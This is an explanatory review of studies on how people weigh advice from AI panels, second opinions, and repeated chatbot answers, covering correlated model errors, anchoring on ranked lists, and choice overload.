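Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested AI panels of different sizes on 260 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing website. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. For each prediction, they gave an answer and their confidence in it, read the advice of one, three or five AIs in turn, and answered again.

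The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make a prediction through a series of questions about the case. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases. The chatbot model GPT-4o wrote a short explanation for each prediction.

People were right about 64% of the time before seeing any advice. In the income task, their final accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, the typical score rose from about 64% to 68%. Panel size made no reliable difference to predictions of reoffending, and people did no better with five AIs than with three in any task.

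The AI-alone baseline was 70%. People with three advisers beat it in the income task, but in the dating task the typical person with three advisers would have done better by copying every answer from one of them.

Five advisers may have added little because their mistakes overlapped, as all the trees learned from the same 500 cases. The published averages imply that panels of three were unanimous on roughly two-thirds of the income cases and more than half of the other cases. Independent advisers of the same accuracy would have been unanimous on 37%. With only 26 to 32 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

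Confidence rose after advice in most groups, regardless of panel size. In the dating task, final confidence averaged 3.81 out of 6 with one AI, 3.87 with three and 3.79 with five. Going from one adviser to three improved accuracy but left confidence about the same, the opposite of what happened with additional football statistics. Participants didn't rate how difficult the predictions were, but they did rate whether the advice made deciding less of a burden, and their answers didn't differ reliably between panel sizes.

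### When the panel agrees and when it splits

Panel size mattered less than whether the advisers agreed. The table shows what people did with panels of three, with the figure for unanimous panels before the figure for 2–1 splits.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept their right answer when the majority was wrong | 21% / 60% | 42% / 75% | 32% / 65% |
| Switched to the right answer when the majority was right | 90% / 46% | 54% / 31% | 59% / 37% |
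| Change in confidence, on a scale from 0 to 6 | +0.51 / −0.21 | +0.40 / −0.23 | +0.40 / −0.22 |

In the income task, people became more confident when the panel was unanimous, but not reliably more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the panel split, even though they became less confident.

People who had disagreed with a unanimous panel about someone's income switched to its answer 84% of the time, yet they ended up right in only 57% of these cases. This implies that the panel was right only about half the time when a person had disagreed with it. If the mistakes of the three advisers and the person had been independent, the panel would have been right about 88% of the time. People presumably agreed with the panel on most of the easy cases, so their disagreement was a sign that the case was unusual, but they usually switched anyway.

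Unanimous advice was more useful in the other two tasks, where it raised both accuracy and confidence.

With panels of five, a single dissenter made people less willing to abandon their own answer. In the reoffending task, 67% of those who had disagreed with the majority switched when the panel was unanimous, 38% when it split 4–1 and 21% when it split 3–2. The figures were 65%, 42% and 28% in the dating task, and 88%, 74% and 30% in the income task, where the difference between unanimous and 4–1 panels was not reliable.

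People's accuracy improved after 4–1 advice in every task, but not reliably after 3–2 advice in any of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information. A simpler but incomplete explanation is that a 3–2 vote is worth no more than one adviser's opinion. A 2–1 vote has the same margin, yet people did benefit from it.

People's confidence followed the vote margin fairly closely. It fell after 2–1 votes and didn't change reliably after 4–1 votes. After 3–2 votes, it fell by 0.62 points in the income task and 0.41 in the reoffending task. One dissenter therefore makes people more cautious in a panel of three but not necessarily in a panel of five, which is appropriate.

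The main weakness of these comparisons is that nobody controlled when the advisers agreed. Decision trees tend to agree on straightforward cases, so people may have reacted to the case as well as to the vote. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses a design that avoids this problem. Participants discuss a topic with three chatbots and report their opinion and confidence after each round. The chatbots all oppose the participant, split two to one in the participant's favour, or change sides one after another.

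### Is it conformity?

In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the room had given it. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that panels of AIs create a similar pressure, although it can also be sensible to follow a unanimous panel because several votes agree.

The researchers' evidence for social pressure is weak. Participants' average ratings of how pushy the AIs felt ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 out of 6. The researchers also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AIs more intelligent, switched more often. Only 3 of the 18 correlations were reliable, and chance alone would produce about one. Some participants did write that they felt they had to go along with the majority, but others described counting votes.

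In a second study, another 88 people got advice from three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. They followed the majority about as often as people advised by plain AIs, and were about as accurate. This suggests that social pressure wasn't the main reason people followed the majority, since more humanlike advisers should have increased that pressure.

The type of question may matter too. Tsuchiya and Baba cite an earlier study of social issues in which people didn't treat agreement among AIs as a sign that the AIs were reliable. The questions in that study had no right answer, so agreement was weaker evidence.

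### A second opinion on every case

When two advisers disagree, the person has to break the tie. Lu and colleagues studied this using film reviews that an AI had labelled positive or negative with 75% accuracy. In their first experiment, 428 people saw the AI's label either alone or beside another person's label.

The second opinions came from workers who had earlier judged the same reviews without AI help. One group of participants saw answers from the three workers who agreed with the AI most often (77% of the time), another from three who agreed half the time, and another from the three who agreed least (30%).

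All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and accuracy didn't change reliably. With the workers who agreed most, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the rise in under-reliance lost more correct answers than the fall in over-reliance gained, for a net loss of about 1.6 points. The two effects would have cancelled out if the AI had been right 66% of the time. A second opinion like this one is therefore more likely to help when the AI is less accurate.

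These were not very good advisers, however. The published agreement rates imply that the three sets of workers were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time. Even the best set was less accurate than the AI, and when the two differed, the AI was right 57% of the time. Participants could gain from the disagreement only if they judged those reviews correctly more than 57% of the time.

Participants probably didn't read the reviews closely. Each review was nearly 300 words long, and they spent about 5 to 8 seconds on it. The experiment may show how people choose between two labels more than how they weigh advice against their own opinion.

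Second opinions also slowed people down, except when they came from the workers who agreed with the AI most. People were more confident in their correct answers when they saw opinions from the workers who agreed with the AI least, but their confidence in wrong answers didn't change reliably. The disagreements probably drove less certain people away from the right label, so those who still chose it were a more confident group. It is less likely that the advice taught people to recognise their correct answers, because it was usually wrong.

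The second experiment, with 516 people, repeated the comparison but told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. This label made no reliable difference. The effects on over-reliance and under-reliance were similar to those in the first experiment, but accuracy fell reliably in two of the four groups with second opinions. The answers labeled as AI actually came from the same workers, so the experiment tested how people react to the label, not how useful a real second AI would be.

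### Second opinions on request

Lu and colleagues found that disagreement made people less likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Ideally, people would see a second opinion only when the AI was wrong, but no system can identify those cases. So in the third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could request one by clicking a button.

Only 31 people in the group with high-agreement workers and 44 in the group with low-agreement workers, a little over a third of each, ever clicked to ask for a second opinion. They asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong (in the high-agreement group, for example, on 51% of those reviews compared with 47% of the others), but the difference could be due to chance.

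The result depends on whether the comparison includes everyone who had the button or only those who used it. Among everyone who had it, under-reliance was higher than among people without it, but neither over-reliance nor accuracy differed reliably. Among the 31 people who used it in the high-agreement group, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people without the button, and under-reliance was not reliably higher. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the low-agreement group, the 44 people who used it had lower over-reliance but higher under-reliance.

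The more favourable comparison is also the weaker one, because participants chose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked had less education and less programming knowledge than those who didn't. The researchers matched each person who asked to someone in the control group with similar recorded characteristics, including age, education and score on a short test of careful thinking, but they couldn't match people on how much they already doubted the AI. A sceptical person may be more likely both to ask for a second opinion and to reject the AI's mistakes, even if the second opinion has no effect.

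In the full comparison, the button raised under-reliance in the high-agreement group, even though two-thirds of that group never saw a second opinion. If those who asked for one don't account for the increase, either the button itself made people doubt the AI or the groups differed by chance. A better experiment would randomly grant or refuse requests for a second opinion, so that everyone in the comparison had wanted one.

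### Agreement that carries no information

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem that AIs tend to agree on easier cases. They had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model assessed each car three times, once from its photographs, once from details such as mileage and age, and once from both. All participants saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two.

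The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore useless as a sign of whether to follow the advice.

| Partial verdicts | Followed correct advice, hidden → shown | Rejected wrong advice, hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 71% → 80% | 38% → 25% |
| Disagreed | 69% → 69% | 46% → 47% |

When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Seeing a disagreement had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points on the cars with matching verdicts because the AI was right three times out of four, so following it more often usually helped. The same display would have lowered accuracy with an AI that was usually wrong. Even the best of the four groups, which also saw explanations, scored only 67%, well below the AI alone.

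This seems to contradict the film-review experiments, in which only disagreement mattered. The difference may come from what people saw on screen. A film reviewer whose two advisers disagreed saw one vote on each side. A car buyer whose partial verdicts disagreed also saw an overall verdict that matched one of them, which looks like a 2–1 majority and suggests that the system has already resolved the disagreement.

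In the car experiment, all the verdicts came from one model, so the same pricing errors could affect all of them. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people took agreement between related sources as extra confirmation, even when told to ignore support that wasn't independent. They can't say whether that happened here. The figures for rejecting wrong advice may also partly reflect the particular cars, since there were only eight wrong verdicts among the matching cars and eight among the others.

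### How independent are different AI models?

Chatbots from different companies often make the same mistakes, so consulting several provides less independent advice than a person might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of better advisers may be less independent.

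The overlap can be even greater on harder material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The standard formula for the number of effective votes is

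effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of advisers and r is the average correlation. Here it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors could never raise the number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

The majority of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli calculates that independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have all been wrong at once.

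The right answers in this test were the majority choices of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But a panel also did worse than the best single model on Colombian law, where the answers are less debatable. The majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. A lawyer who read all 15 answers would almost always see a correct one but would still have to pick it out, and counting votes would be a worse way to choose than trusting the best model. The lawyer would need to check the answers against something other than the vote, such as the text of the law.

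Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows how little choosing among several models' answers may help. Anyone who must pick one of the answers will be wrong whenever all the models are. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and someone who picked a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have scored 96.7%. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini each question and a summary of every model's strengths, and asked it to choose a model. It chose the best overall model every time, so it did no better than using that model alone.

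People can reject every AI adviser and rely on their own knowledge, but they lose that benefit when they give up a correct answer because several AIs agree on a wrong one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that models from different providers also shared confident errors more often than chance would predict, so neither agreement nor confidence reliably shows when people should keep their own answer.

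The most useful second adviser is one that makes mistakes on different questions from the first. Chen found that combinations of different models did better than repeated answers from one model when the models were similarly good. A clinic or law firm could test candidates on past cases with known answers and count how often they are both wrong. Their separate scores would not show this, because two programs that are each right 70% of the time could both be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 30% of the cases.

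## Several chatbot answers to the same question

A person can also collect several opinions from one chatbot by asking it the same question repeatedly. Matching answers are usually weaker evidence than agreement between different models, because they all come from the same model and can share its errors.

### Why the answers differ

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the plant worker describes a spotted leaf, and the model gives "Septoria" a 60% chance of being the first word and "early" a 40% chance. If the worker asks many times, about 60% of the answers will start with Septoria leaf spot and the rest with early blight. Each word depends on those before it, so an answer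 that starts with early blight will usually go on to give reasons for early blight.

A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the chances stay at 60% and 40%. At 0.5, they become 69% and 31%, and near zero the software picks "Septoria" almost every time. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent, but it doesn't help if the leaf has early blight.

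A chatbot's most common answer to a question can be wrong, as with this logic puzzle. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) collected ten answers from GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten began by naming Keira and only two by naming Clarissa. In two of the eight, the reasoning that followed pointed to Clarissa.

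### What agreement is evidence of

Repeating a question measures how strongly the model favours an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. If a model gets a particular yes-or-no question wrong 70% of the time, the majority of three attempts will be wrong 78% of the time, and the majority of a hundred will almost always be wrong.

Agreement between attempts is still useful if the model is more consistent on questions that it usually gets right. Suppose it answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and is right 90% of the time on 60 of them and 30% of the time on the other 40. A single attempt is right 66% of the time. When three attempts agree, they are right 76% of the time. Three separate programs with the same average accuracy and independent errors would be right 88% of the time when they agreed. Using the majority answer from the model's three attempts on every question would raise its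 accuracy only from 66% to 67%.

### One, two or three passages

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied how readers interpret these differences. They first collected 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers by repeating questions, rewording them or asking whether an answer was correct. Most often, the answers in a pair differed only in wording, but some pairs differed in their details and others in the main answer.

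The main experiment used the last kind of disagreement. Its 252 participants, all native English speakers in the United States or Britain, said which European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science. Then 36 of them read one AI-generated passage on the question, 72 read two and 144 read three. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Lee and colleagues assigned 18 people to every possible sequence of right and wrong passages. Participants then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's capability out of 7.

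People rated the AI as less capable when its passages disagreed. Lee and colleagues also conclude that disagreement improved comprehension, but the evidence for this is weak. Average comprehension scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. An improvement appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were correct. The adjusted improvement was about 0.13 standard deviations overall and 0.11 with two passages, but was not reliable with three.

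That adjustment can't isolate the effect of disagreement. The passages disagree exactly when some but not all of them are right, so the share that are right determines whether they disagree. The apparent benefit may only mean that people who read one right passage and one wrong one did better than people who read only wrong ones. The score is also an odd measure of comprehension, because someone who understood a passage about Germany would lose marks for answering "Germany".

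The results are clearest for people whose first answer differed from the AI's. The table shows how many of them switched to the answer that all or most of the passages gave.

| Passages | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three that split 2–1 | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

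When there was no disagreement, 95% of people switched to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When one of three passages disagreed, 71% switched when the majority answer was right and 69% when it was wrong. As in the film-review experiments, disagreement made people more reluctant to follow the AI but didn't help them tell when it was wrong. One person who saw a wrong majority answer explained, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

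These figures may exaggerate how readily people believe a chatbot. Participants answered questions about passages they had just read and couldn't look anything up, so some may have reported what the passages said without believing it.

Lee and colleagues then resampled their data to estimate the effects of AIs that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. At every level of accuracy, comprehension was better with two passages than with one, and worse with three. The advantage of two passages grew as the AI became more accurate. Disagreement between the passages can't explain this growth, because two passages from an AI that is right 98% of the time will nearly always agree. At 98%, the comparison depends mostly on the 18 people in each group who saw only correct passages, and resampling their answers adds no new evidence.

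The researchers recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than about 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. This is a reasonable way to discourage people from accepting a doubtful answer, but the experiment doesn't establish where the cut-off should be.

### Ten answers and nineteen people

Swoopes and colleagues tested a larger increase, from one answer to ten. Their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question three times: with a single GPT-4 answer, with ten plain answers, and with ten answers with similar passages highlighted in colour. The questions were the puzzle about Keira, two factual questions and a request for advice on work-life balance.

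Ratings of trust, workload and how human the AI seemed did not differ reliably between the three displays. With so few people, the study would usually have detected only a fairly large effect, of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it can't rule out a moderate rise or fall in trust. The four questions could also have had opposite effects that cancelled out, and only four or five people saw each one. The researchers found some differences between questions, but they ran many tests and treat these results only as hints for larger studies.

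The interviews are more useful because they show how people can interpret several answers, though not how common each interpretation is. Several participants took agreement between answers as a sign of accuracy. One said they "wouldn't even check Google" if the main answer stayed the same. Another thought that ten matching answers meant the model was probably using a reliable source.

Reactions to disagreement varied more. One participant who saw conflicting answers to the logic puzzle concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Another, who saw ten varied answers about who invented the lightbulb, called the system "really knowledgeable", but also said that frequent disagreement would reduce their trust. This was the only one of the 19 participants who took variety as a sign of knowledge. If they were a random sample, the true share of people who do so could be anywhere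 from under 1% to about 26%.

One participant who had asked for advice gave a different reason for trusting the longer display more: "I can always find some information that I really approve of."

A small study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, suggests that repeated answers can also reassure people. Sixteen people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. In the 47 second attempts, people became more confident 19 times and less confident 8 times, but changed their answer only 3 times. The reasons they gave for greater confidence included ChatGPT repeating its answer, checking sources and getting more information, so repetition may explain only part of the increase.

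### Contradictions, explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment on how people use a single answer. They asked 308 Americans eight hard two-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. The chatbot was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

| What came with the answer | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Overall accuracy | Average confidence out of 7 |
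|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 44% | 4.7 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 5.4 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 5.5 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 51% | 5.7 |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw both explanations and sources were more confident than people who saw only sources, and no more accurate. When answers came with neither, people followed wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help.

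The benefit of sources depends on people using them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of this difference may arise because people who check sources differ from those who don't, or because people checked answers they already doubted. The links in the study were mostly accurate and relevant, which isn't always true of a chatbot's sources.

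Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is about half. People followed the contradictory explanations 70% of the time and the consistent ones 83%. The researchers hadn't introduced the contradictions deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show how often people would reject a right answer because of a careless mistake in its reasoning.

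Most people therefore followed the wrong answer even when the contradiction was obvious. Telling people more about what a chatbot is may not help much either. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that describing chatbots as machines may reduce reliance on inconsistent answers, but that such messages generally seem to have little effect on reliance.

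### When there is no right answer

People also use AI for work that has no single right answer, such as writing an email or designing a product. Coverage has no clear meaning for this kind of work, because several suggestions may be good and a person can edit or combine them. More suggestions might improve the result but make the work slower or more tiring, so studies need to measure quality, speed and fatigue separately.

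In *Better Together?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2022), 32 software engineers at IBM had 30 minutes to translate a program from Java into Python. Half had one AI translation to work from and half had five. Each engineer also translated a different program without AI.

*The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) tested a shorter and easier task, writing emails. 156 people each wrote four emails while an AI suggested zero, one, three or six phrases at a time, each at most four words long.

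In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students to choose the best AI-generated drone for each of three jobs from sets of 2, 8 or 16 designs. The students judged the designs from pictures, from performance figures and from both. The table gives the results for performance figures alone.

| Outcome | Code: one → five translations | Emails: one → six phrases | Drones: 2 → 16 designs |
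|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 50% → 52% of functions correct | Not rated | 97% → 42% chose the best design |
| Time | Fixed at 30 minutes | 188 → 247 seconds per email | Not compared |
| Effort | Mental demand 10 → 14 out of 20 | No reliable change in how easy writing felt | Not rated |
| Satisfaction | 3 of 16 wanted more → 9 of 16 wanted fewer | 34% → 44% thought the number was right | Not rated |

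The 97% is a calculation from the published statistics, and the paper's text implies an even higher figure.

The engineers did no better with five translations than with one, but found the work harder. Their frustration averaged 9.1 out of 20 with five translations, 4.9 with one, and 8.6 without AI. One translation therefore seems to have made the work easier, and adding four more seems to have cancelled that benefit.

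The paper also lists 0.50 errors per line of code with five translations, which is almost certainly a misprint for about 0.30, because the figure with one translation was 0.32 and the average for all the engineers with AI was 0.31. If the 0.50 were correct, it would suggest that the extra translations did serious harm.

The quality of the translations mattered much more than the number. Engineers made 0.22 errors per line when the researchers gave them the AI's better translations and 0.40 when they gave them its worse ones. With five translations, some engineers chose one to correct, while others copied pieces from several and sometimes left parts out.

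Seeing more suggested phrases appeared to help email writers in some ways. They accepted and kept a suggestion from 10% of lists with one phrase and 19% of lists with six, and they edited accepted phrases less often when the lists were longer. Buschek and colleagues infer that a choice of phrases helps people find a suitable one. People may also have settled for the closest option. Without ratings of the finished emails, we can't tell which explanation is right.

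Showing three phrases may be a better compromise than showing six. Of the writers who saw three, 62% thought the number was right, and emails took an average of 209 seconds, which wasn't reliably longer than with one phrase. Non-native speakers accepted suggestions more often than native speakers did as the lists grew, so the best number may depend on how much help the writer needs.

### When a long menu makes choosing harder

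*Choice overload* means that extra options make people choose less well or feel worse about choosing. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happened with the drones because people can keep only a few options in mind at once, but their results don't establish that it did.

Accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, but guessing would also become less accurate, falling from 50% with 2 designs to 6% with 16. People also did a different job for each number of designs, so the job with 16 may simply have been harder. Only the best design counted as correct, so a close second counted as a failure. Yet someone who picks the third-best of 16 designs may end up with a better drone than someone who picks the better of two.

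Xu and colleagues identified the best design by giving equal weight to hovering time, cost and two measures of lifting power, but that choice is open to question. When participants chose between two designs, the supposedly better one had an unusual shape. Nearly everyone chose it when they saw only the performance figures, but only about 65% did when they could also see a picture. This could reflect prejudice against odd-looking drones or sensible doubt about whether the simulation had missed something. Some participants worried that asymmetrical drones would be harder to build or maintain.

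The code and email results suggest that long menus are more of a burden when each option is hard to judge. Each code translation was about 60 lines long, so reading all five meant checking some 300 lines for different mistakes. Email writers could ignore six short phrases and keep typing, but those who accepted a phrase took 5.5 seconds when shown six and 2.4 seconds when shown only one, and these delays add up over an email.

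Long menus should also be less useful when the options are nearly the same. The engineers' five translations came from one model and often had similar faults, so the four extra ones added reading but few better alternatives. Lee and colleagues suggest automatically grouping chatbot answers that make the same point, then showing one passage for each of the two most common answers and how often each came up, so that people don't have to read ten versions of one answer. But for the puzzle about Keira, going by the opening sentences, this would show 80% beside the wrong name and 20% beside the right one. A reader could easily mistake those percentages for the chance that each answer is correct.

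## How many options to show, worked out mathematically

Experiments have compared only a few list lengths, such as one, five or ten. A mathematical model can compare any length and makes it easier to see under which assumptions a longer list helps or harms.

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies an algorithm that ranks n items and shows its top k to a person, who picks one. The algorithm and the person are both trying to find the single best item, and both make mistakes. With k = 1, the algorithm decides alone, and with k = n, the person does. The person can choose only from the list, so accuracy is the chance that the list includes the best item (coverage) times the chance that the person picks it when it's there.

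### A model of noisy rankings

Donahue and colleagues mainly used the Mallows model, a standard description of rankings with errors that dates from 1957. It counts the pairs of items that a ranking puts in the wrong order, and each extra wrong pair makes the ranking less likely by the same factor. The probability of a ranking with d wrong pairs is

probability = e^(−φd) / Z

where φ measures accuracy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

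Suppose the plant clinic's program ranks three diseases. A is the right answer, B is the most plausible wrong answer and C is far-fetched. If each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely (φ is about 0.69), the six possible rankings have these probabilities.

| Ranking | Wrong pairs | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 8/21 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 |
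| B, A, C | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/8 | 1/21 |

The program ranks A first in 12 of 21 cases, so it is right 57.1% of the time on its own. A worker who ranks the diseases independently with the same accuracy is also right 57.1% of the time.

Now suppose the program shows its top two and the worker picks one. The program shows A and B 12 times out of 21, A and C 6 times, and B and C 3 times. The worker ranks A above B 14 times out of 21 and A above C 16 times. The chance of ending up with A is

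12/21 × 14/21 + 6/21 × 16/21 = 264/441, or 59.9%

In this example, a worker choosing between the program's top two options is right 2.7 percentage points more often than either would be alone. The worker corrects the program's first choice in 20.0% of cases and replaces a correct first choice with a wrong one in 17.2%. Even someone who saw both complete rankings and combined them perfectly would be right only 59.9% of the time, so a list of two leaves out nothing useful here.

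Donahue and colleagues proved that if a person and an algorithm are equally accurate and rank independently, showing the person two suggestions beats either the person or the algorithm alone for any number of items above two. Their proof pairs each case in which the person corrects the algorithm's wrong first choice with one in which the person rejects a right first choice. Swapping the best item and the algorithm's first choice in both rankings turns the first case into the second. With two suggestions, the swap removes one error from the algorithm's ranking but adds at least one to the person's, so each correction is at least as likely as the mistake it is paired with, and sometimes more likely.

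*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to longer lists. At equal accuracy, the person does better with any list that has more than one option but leaves out at least one.

### When the algorithm's order sways the person

The worker in this example ignores the order of the two names on the screen. To model anchoring, Donahue and colleagues replaced the count of wrong pairs in the person's ranking with a weighted average:

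(1 − w) × pairs that differ from the true order + w × pairs that differ from the algorithm's order

At w = 0 the person ranks independently. At w = 1 the person treats the algorithm's order as the truth and departs from it only by accident.

With full anchoring, the worker keeps the program's first choice two-thirds of the time and switches to its second choice one-third of the time, regardless of which is right. The program ranks A first in 12 cases out of 21 and second in 6. Accuracy is therefore 12/21 × 2/3 + 6/21 × 1/3, or 47.6%, almost 10 percentage points lower than the program alone.

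The same pairing of cases explains the loss. Swapping the two names in both rankings turns a rescue into a spoiled answer. A fully anchored worker still agrees with the program exactly as much as before, so the worker's ranking is no less likely. The program's ranking now has fewer errors and is therefore more likely, so the spoiled answer is more likely than the rescue. Donahue and colleagues proved that a fully anchored person does worse than the algorithm alone with any list of two or more options, however accurate either of them is.

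Full anchoring is an extreme case, but weaker anchoring can also cancel the benefit of showing more than one option. In the three-disease example, the benefit of showing two names disappears when w reaches about 0.24. In simulations with five items, Donahue and colleagues found that partly anchored people could still benefit if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. With strong anchoring, the best list had one item.

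The assumption that order matters has good support. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites eye-tracking and click records showing that people favour results near the top of search pages. The dermatologists' choices also depended on where a button was.

Designers may still have reason to show the order. In the plant and animal experiment, the AI's ranking made people more accurate, because the AI was more accurate than they were on their own. But they did worse than the AI alone. Anchoring could explain this, and so could a tendency to overrule the AI's correct answers.

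### Who should choose when one knows more

Suppose either the worker or the program improves, so that each extra wrong pair makes a ranking 40% as likely instead of 50%. Alone, the one that improved is now right 64.1% of the time, while the other is still right 57.1% of the time. Together they are right 64.4% of the time if the worker improved, but 62.3% if the program did. In the second case, the clinic would do better to take the program's first answer.

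Extra skill is worth more in making the final choice than in making the shortlist, because the shortlist only has to include the right answer, while the final choice has to be the right answer. Donahue and colleagues state this result backwards in one of their lemmas, but their proof and the surrounding text make the intended meaning clear.

There is also more room for improvement when the worker is the more accurate of the two. If the program is right 57.1% of the time, two suggestions help any worker who is at least as accurate, up to a solo accuracy of about 64.8%. A worker who is right 57.1% of the time can use the list to beat the program only if the program's accuracy is below about 61.4%. This fits the experiments in which doctors improved with a language model's help but scored below the model, though only loosely, because doctors could write down diagnoses that weren't on the list.

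It also matters which wrong answers appear beside the right one. Song and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sometimes confuses the best of three routes with the second-best. She picks the best route 90% of the time on her own. If a map program shows her only the best and the worst, she always picks the best.

In the disease example, suppose the program tends to rank C above B, the reverse of their true order, but is just as good at putting A first, so on its own it is still right 57.1% of the time. With two suggestions, the worker is right 62.6% of the time instead of 59.9%, because A appears more often beside C, which is easier to reject than B. Song and colleagues proved that, when only the best item matters, the most helpful algorithm ranks that item first and all the others in reverse order.

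Nobody can arrange a list that way on purpose without already knowing the right answer, so the result is more useful as a warning that better software can make the final choice harder, as it did with face recognition.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Many decisions have no single right answer, and the person wants the best of several drafts, designs or treatments. In these cases, a longer list can improve the choice but also make the person too optimistic about it. In 2006, the decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler called this excess optimism the *optimizer's curse*. When estimates are uncertain, the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated.

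Suppose five options vary in true quality around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A person scores each option with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The errors follow a bell curve and average zero, so the person doesn't overrate options on average.

1. Independent variances add up, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.
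2. The highest of five independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking option therefore scores 1.16 × 1.41, or 1.64.
3. Half the variance in the scores comes from real quality and half from error. On average, then, half of an option's lead over the mean is real, which is 0.82.
4. The person expects 1.64 and gets 0.82. The choice is 0.82 better than an option picked at random, and the person overestimates it by the same amount.

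If all five options are equally good, their scores vary only because of error, with a standard deviation of 1. The top score averages 1.16, but choosing that option gains nothing, so the whole 1.16 is overestimation.

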